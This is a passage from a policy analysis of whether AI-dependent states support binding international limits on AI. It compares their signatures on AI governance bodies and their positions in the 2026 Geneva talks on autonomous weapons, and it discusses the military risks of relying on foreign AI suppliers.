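| India | Catching up | Signed | Not open | – | Signed |
| Canada | Catching up | Signed | Signed | – | – |
| Netherlands | Chokepoint | Signed | Through the EU | – | Signed |
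| Japan | Chokepoint | Signed | Signed | – | Signed |
| South Korea | Chokepoint | Signed | Not open | – | Signed |
| Taiwan | Chokepoint | – | Not open | – | Separate statement |
| United States | Leader | Signed | Signed | – | Founder |
| China | Leader | Signed | Not open | Founder | – |

All 12 dependent states have signed or endorsed at least one text, and nine signed at Bletchley, but so did both leaders. A more basic problem with the comparison is that almost every country is compute-dependent, so dependent states will make up most of the members of any large organisation, whatever their reasons for joining.

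A better test is to compare more dependent states with less dependent ones. In this table, the three that joined WAICO are all far behind in computing power, while all four chokepoint states are in or close to Pax Silica. There are simpler explanations for this apparent pattern. Pax Silica was designed around chips and chipmaking equipment, so Washington had most reason to recruit the countries that make them. All four also rely on American military support. Kenya and Costa Rica are both far behind, yet one joined the Chinese-led body and the other the American-led one, so their dependence on AI suppliers cannot explain their different choices.

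Signatures on the convention come closest to showing that dependent states support binding rules. Of the six dependent states in the table that could join, only Costa Rica has neither signed nor joined through the EU. But the United States, which is not a dependent state, also signed under President Biden. The six are also mostly rich democracies that already had similar laws or were preparing them.

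No state, including Kenya, Japan, the United States and China, has accepted binding limits on dangerous AI, so states can't be compared on this measure. No agreement with such limits has been opened for signature, including the superintelligence treaties that strategists have proposed. Neither the lack of binding commitments nor the 80 signatures in New Delhi is evidence of whether dependent states want such limits.

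### States that joined both sides

Membership of both WAICO and Pax Silica might indicate hedging, since a state in both keeps a formal tie to each superpower. Kazakhstan is the clearest case. It joined the American-led Pax Silica at the June summit and signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai three weeks later. A deputy prime minister who is also minister for AI signed for Kazakhstan (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment*, 2026), so the government presumably chose this deliberately. Georgia did something similar with a different pair of agreements, signing the Council of Europe's convention in 2024 and then joining WAICO.

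Fewer states seem to have joined both bodies than chance would produce. If 38 of the UN's 193 members joined one, about 24 joined the other, and the choices were unrelated, nearly five states would be in both. Countries appear to be choosing according to their existing alliances. American pressure, like the draft State Department letter against "duplicative initiatives", may also discourage them from joining both. Kazakhstan evidently considered the two memberships compatible.

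But counting memberships misses most hedging. Malaysia joined WAICO and has since told its data centres to follow American chip rules. Singapore helped found Pax Silica, yet some of its institutions are comfortable building on Chinese models. For a government that wants to survive a cutoff, the AI systems its hospitals and banks can run matter more than the organisations it belongs to.

Many governments also attended the Shanghai conference without signing. Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) puts official attendance at 102 countries and international organisations, far more than the 29 countries that signed. Some may join later, some may be waiting to see whether the organisation is useful, and others may have come only for the trade fair.

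### Why cheap signatures are weak evidence

A signature is evidence of a government's intentions only if governments with different intentions are less likely to sign. Suppose that 50 out of 100 dependent governments would accept real limits on AI and 50 would not. A declaration that imposes no obligations might attract 48 of the willing and 45 of the unwilling. About 52% of the signatories would then be willing, barely more than the 50% among all dependent governments. If a treaty with inspections and limits attracted 30 of the willing and 2 of the unwilling, about 94% of its members would be willing.

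These numbers are invented, but the New Delhi Declaration looks much more like the first case. The drawback of the second case is that 20 governments that were willing in principle would have stayed out of the treaty, perhaps because they could not afford inspections or did not trust the inspectors. A demanding agreement therefore gives good information about the states that join it but much less about those that don't.

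Ratification is a bigger step than signing because parliaments usually have to approve it and the state then accepts legal duties. The convention has 21 signatures but only one ratification, so a list of signatories clearly exaggerates how many states have accepted obligations. Some governments may only be slow, since treaties often take years to get through parliaments, and others may have signed only for publicity. The totals don't show which explanation applies to which government.

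### Wanting rules or wanting technology

The first of two main interpretations of this record is that dependent states would accept strong rules but nobody has offered them any. They attended every forum, many helped outvote the United States on the scientific panel, and those at Seoul were willing to discuss thresholds for severe risk. On this view, the leading powers are to blame for the lack of a treaty, since they have most of the frontier developers and therefore the most to limit.

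Another possibility is that dependent states use governance talks to get technology. Governments' ranking in the Geneva consultations fits this well. So does what the two new organisations offer. WAICO offers training and open models, and Pax Silica promises to try to share the best American technology. In a July discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues, participants said that many Pax Silica signatories wanted reassurance about access to American frontier models after the Fable 5 cutoff. They described WAICO as more for show than a source of clear commitments. They also thought it had few African participants, which is harder to accept because ten of its 29 original signatories were African.

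An Asian diplomat described China's appeal similarly in TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), saying that China "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries". The diplomat pointed to Chinese progress in training and infrastructure in South-east Asia and did not mention safety.

The second interpretation explains more of what governments have asked for, especially those far behind. The joint statement on AI opportunity fits the first especially poorly, because 34 governments besides the United States endorsed a text that leans towards lighter regulation. They may not have meant much by it, though. If a statement of support for safety is weak evidence because a government gives up nothing by making it, so is a statement of support for growth, and a government worried about its access to American models had an obvious reason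 to sign.

A state can also want both computing power and limits on AI. In the NPT talks, Mexico demanded both civil nuclear technology and disarmament, and it joined a treaty that promised some of each. A country such as Kenya could want subsidised computing power for itself and a halt to superintelligence in the United States and China. It would give up little under such a halt, so its support is plausible but hard to verify. A dependent government would provide more useful evidence by proposing the text of a limit, or offering to let inspectors into its own data centres, before anyone had promised it chips in return.

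### What Washington and Beijing put on offer

Dependent states can choose only among the agreements that exist, and the leading powers strongly influence which ones do. US President Trump and Chinese President Xi discussed AI at talks in Shenzhen in November 2026. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that Trump warned regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control.

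Xi's position sounds closer to what a safety regime would need, but China has written no such requirement into the organisation it leads. When it ratified the WAICO agreement that month, its foreign ministry spokesman emphasised practical cooperation and capacity-building for developing countries. China may be keeping limits for direct talks with the United States because accepting them alone would be risky, or it may find the language of safety useful for winning support. A draft agreement with inspections of Chinese data centres would be much better evidence of its intentions than a speech.

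For now, a dependent government that wants binding limits has no powerful sponsor. Working with Washington may bring better access, but also pressure to regulate lightly. WAICO offers training and open models but nothing that would restrain China's own developers. In talks on autonomous weapons, governments have at least had proposed prohibitions to support or oppose. A coalition of dependent states could draft its own limits on frontier AI, but it would then face the problem Leicht raises of how to make those leading in AI comply.

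A few days after the Shenzhen talks, Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a globally inclusive framework for managing AI's risks, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). His term ends on 31 December 2026, so a successor will have to pursue it. Chatham House notes that a new secretary-general could not abolish the Global Dialogue, which the General Assembly created, but could give it less priority. The participants whom Tanner and colleagues quote doubted that the Assembly would achieve much unless the United States and China cooperated on specific problems. They suggested starting with responses to incidents involving open-weight models or with reporting AI risks in the financial system.

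## Treaty talks on autonomous weapons as a comparison

Governments have not yet had to accept or refuse a treaty limiting frontier AI, but in November 2026 they had to decide whether to negotiate binding limits on autonomous weapons. These weapons can find and attack a target without a person approving that particular strike. For example, a soldier might launch a drone towards enemy lines and leave it to identify the tanks and select one to hit. Dependent states had to take a position knowing that the United States opposed binding rules, so these talks are a better test of their willingness to support such rules than the AI summits are.

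### How the Geneva talks ended

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties. Governments adopted it in 1980 as a framework to which they could add protocols on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol. The most recent one dates from 2003, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026).

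An expert group chaired by the Netherlands had been drafting possible rules since 2024. In September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons (Geo News, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). A month later Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a protocol over 25 days in 2027 (Løvold, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, 2026). All seven depend on other countries for compute, and neither superpower sponsored their proposal.

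The decision fell to a conference that ran from 16 November until the early hours of 21 November. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) lists the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of legally binding rules and some 100 states as supporters. The Guardian, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), counted more than 100 supporters. Despite this support, the parties did not commit to binding rules but agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

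*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text weakened overnight. Supporters started with a plan to negotiate a binding protocol, then offered "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected to those words, and by half past three the draft no longer contained them. Løvold works for an organisation that wants a treaty, but the ABC News report describes the same result.

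The consensus rule also makes each government's position harder to read. A state with doubts about a treaty could publicly support negotiations, confident that Russia would block them. A state that wanted to keep its options open could say little and let Russia take the blame.

### How firm the support was

Fewer states supported the proposals as they became more specific.

| What states supported | Number of states |
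|---|---|
| A UN resolution calling for negotiations on "an instrument", October 2026 | 163 |
| A legally binding treaty in general, at any time since monitoring began | 130 |
| Negotiations based on the expert group's text, by September 2026 | 76 |
| A strict negotiating mandate, October 2026 | 50 |

The 163 votes came in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every UN member. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and nine states abstained. A state could vote for this resolution without wanting a treaty, because an "instrument" does not have to be legally binding.

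Automated Decision Research, which tracks what governments say in the talks, reports that 76 states were ready to negotiate on the text (*Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). Of these, 70 were CCW parties, just over half the membership. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026) reports that the 50 states that wanted a strict mandate included France, Germany and Italy but not Britain.

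Support was also weaker among the most active states. Automated Decision Research lists 26 countries that spoke at least five times at the March 2026 session. Half of them supported a binding treaty, eight did not, and five had not declared a position. About two-thirds of all UN members have expressed support. Governments probably speak more often when they expect a treaty to affect their own forces, so the UN-wide total includes many states that would give up little.

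The United States voted for the first UN resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 and against the latest one. This change gives a rough test of whether dependent states follow their main supplier. If its partners had followed, votes in favour should have dropped sharply. In the First Committee they fell from 164 in 2023 to 161 in 2024 (Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*) and 156 in 2025 (Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*), then rose to 163 in 2026, although that year's text asked for more. The full Assembly passed the 2025 resolution by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025). Dependent states evidently felt free to vote against American wishes, as they did over the UN's scientific panel on AI, at least when the vote did not oblige them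 to do anything.

In 2025, more states abstained from a UN committee's vote on AI in nuclear command systems than from its vote on autonomous weapons. The nuclear resolution, which addressed the risks of using AI in those systems, passed by 115 to 8 with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, compared with only 8 abstentions on autonomous weapons. Japan, which relies on American nuclear protection, abstained on the nuclear resolution. It cited the balance between AI's opportunities and risks, as Transcend Media Service's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems* reports. That may have been the real reason, but Japan also has an obvious motive not to criticise how the United States runs the weapons that defend it.

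Even voluntary commitments have lost ground. Gupta (2026), in *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*, reports that 35 states endorsed a non-binding declaration at the February 2026 summit on responsible military AI in A Coruña, Spain, down from about 60 at each of the two earlier summits. Neither the United States nor China signed. Gupta blames the decline on the great powers' weaker commitment to international cooperation. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why so many smaller states didn't endorse a text that would have required almost nothing of them.

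### What separates supporters from reluctant states

The seven states below all depend on others for compute. The last three columns describe their general military position.

| State | Position on a treaty | Large arms industry | Armed rival nearby | Superpower ally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | Proposed negotiations | No | No | No |
| Brazil | Proposed negotiations | Yes | No | No |
| Costa Rica | Co-sponsored the 2025 resolution | No | No | No formal protector of its own |
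| Philippines | Co-sponsored the 2025 resolution | No | Yes, China at sea | United States |
| India | Voted against the 2023 resolution | Yes | Yes, Pakistan and China | No |
| South Korea | Prefers rules based on existing law | Yes | Yes, North Korea | United States |
| Turkey | Abstained in 2023 | Yes | Yes, wars on its borders | United States, through NATO |

Austria's foreign minister, Beate Meinl-Reisinger, told a forum in New York in September that it was "time for an international instrument". The Philippines co-sponsored the forum, according to *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026) by the Future of Life Institute, which helped organise it. Brazil pushed for negotiations but was willing to compromise. On the last day its ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that diplomats could not leave "with empty hands". Costa Rica hosted a regional conference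 in 2023 that called for a treaty, but it has no army, so its support is weak evidence of what a state would sacrifice. Support from the Philippines is better evidence because the country has a much more serious security problem.

The reluctant states have been less hostile than Russia. In 2023 India said the matter belonged in the Geneva forum, where it can block any text it dislikes. South Korea joined the United States, Japan, Britain and three others that year in proposing draft articles that mostly apply existing humanitarian law to these weapons. None of India, South Korea and Turkey voted against the October 2026 resolution. All three spoke often in the March talks, and by the last morning of the September session only Russia, the United States and South Korea had spoken ten times or more. Speaking that often shows that South Korea cared about the result, but not whether it was trying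 to weaken the text or make it workable.

Access to computing power explains very little of this difference. The Philippines and South Korea both need foreign chips but take different positions. Of the five states that voted against the 2026 resolution, only the United States leads in AI computing power. China, the other leader, did not vote against it.

Reliance on an ally doesn't explain much either, since the Philippines and South Korea have defence treaties with the United States. Egypt has received American military aid for decades, yet it told the UN in October that negotiators should have a fixed deadline. Its representative had said after voting for the 2023 resolution that an algorithm must not fully control decisions to kill, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023).

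The split in the table best matches whether a state has both a nearby enemy and an industry that could make these weapons. India, South Korea and Turkey have both, while none of the four supporters does. Turkey exports armed drones, so a strict treaty could reduce its sales as well as limit its own arsenal. India has already used AI-assisted targeting against Pakistan, in the May 2025 conflict, according to Gupta. But seven chosen cases cannot establish a rule, and France and Germany are exceptions. Both have large arms industries and worry about Russia, yet they called for a strict mandate. Pakistan also faces a stronger neighbour and has long supported a treaty. A state that expects its rival to build better autonomous weapons may want a ban for the same reason that a follower in an AI race may want a pause.

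The treaty banning anti-personnel landmines provides better evidence on nearby enemies. Swissinfo journalist Burkhalter notes that several countries have recently withdrawn from it. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Their suppliers and industries had changed much less than the threat they faced. A state that joins an AI agreement in a calm period might likewise leave if it came to fear an attack.

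### Relying on foreign AI in war

Armed forces that use foreign technology can lose it in the middle of an operation. Gupta describes how Ukrainian sea drones heading for Russian ships in 2022 lost their connection and washed ashore because Elon Musk had decided not to activate his company's Starlink satellite internet in the area. Nearly four years later, the American company Planet Labs withheld satellite images of Iran and the surrounding region at the White House's request. France sold India Rafale fighter jets but kept the source code for the radar and mission computer, so India needs French permission to add its own weapons.

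AI could make such restrictions harder to notice. A supplier might slow a model's responses slightly or quietly replace it with an older version, and the customer might not know whether the cause was technical or political. Gupta points out that a delay of 200 milliseconds could ruin a strike. No supplier is publicly known to have done this to a foreign military's AI, but armed forces have to plan for it because they might find out only in battle.

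Foreign-owned data centres can also draw attacks. During the war between the United States and Iran that began in February 2026, Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. Gupta calls these the first publicly confirmed military strikes on commercial AI infrastructure. In March, Iran named 18 technology companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Google, as legitimate targets, citing their contribution to the American war effort. A Gulf government that hosts an American data centre gets computing power and possibly some influence in Washington, but it also becomes a target in wars it did not start.

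The strikes do not seem to have driven the Gulf states away from their supplier or towards new rules. Neither Bahrain nor the UAE is known to have led a call for a treaty protecting data centres. The UAE then secured easier access to American chips in July. It may have concluded that American protection had become more valuable, or it may have invested too much in American technology to change course within a few months.

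India and South Korea have responded to dependence mainly with sovereign AI programmes. Because these still need foreign chips, Gupta recommends contracts that forbid suppliers from withdrawing service during a conflict. She also wants companies to keep civilian and military computing on separate sites, so that an enemy has less reason to attack the machines that hospitals use. These rules would help dependent states, but a treaty on autonomous weapons would not provide them. It would restrict what a government's weapons may do but still let its supplier switch them off, so fear of a cutoff gives a government little reason to sign.

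The Gulf strikes could complicate a frontier AI agreement. Inspectors could most easily monitor a few large data centres in known places, but after the strikes a military planner might want to spread the chips across many sites or put them underground. A host government would also want to know whether inspectors' records could help someone choose targets.

### Why positions on weapons may not carry over to frontier models

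Many countries can build autonomous weapons without a large data centre. A small model that recognises vehicles can run on a cheap chip inside a drone, and developing it takes far less computing power than developing a frontier model. At the New York forum, Nigeria's defence minister, Christopher Musa, said that these technologies were becoming more accessible and would spread beyond a few advanced states. A supplier that refused to sell Turkey the best AI chips could slow its work on a frontier model but would struggle to stop its drone makers. In the weapons talks, suppliers therefore mostly lack the threats and rewards that make dependence matter for frontier AI.

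Compliance is also harder to check than it would be for large training runs, because a software update might turn a drone that needs human approval to fire into one that doesn't. India could reasonably refuse a weapons treaty because it doubts that Pakistan would comply, yet accept limits it could verify on large training runs. Musa raised the same concern when he asked for rules assuring states that restraint will not undermine "their legitimate security interests".

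Conversely, Brazil or Austria might support a ban on autonomous weapons for humanitarian reasons but reject a limit on frontier training if it seemed to keep their companies permanently behind. South Korea has reasons to resist both, because it faces North Korea and has budgeted billions of dollars for a frontier model. But we cannot infer from its position on autonomous weapons whether it would stop that project if the United States and China stopped theirs.

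Supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty can now try to negotiate one outside the CCW, as the states behind the landmine ban and the 2017 nuclear ban treaty did in other forums. Such a treaty could be worthwhile even if the United States and Russia didn't join, since its members would give up weapons they could otherwise build or buy. Dependent states would gain much less from a frontier AI treaty that the United States and China didn't join.
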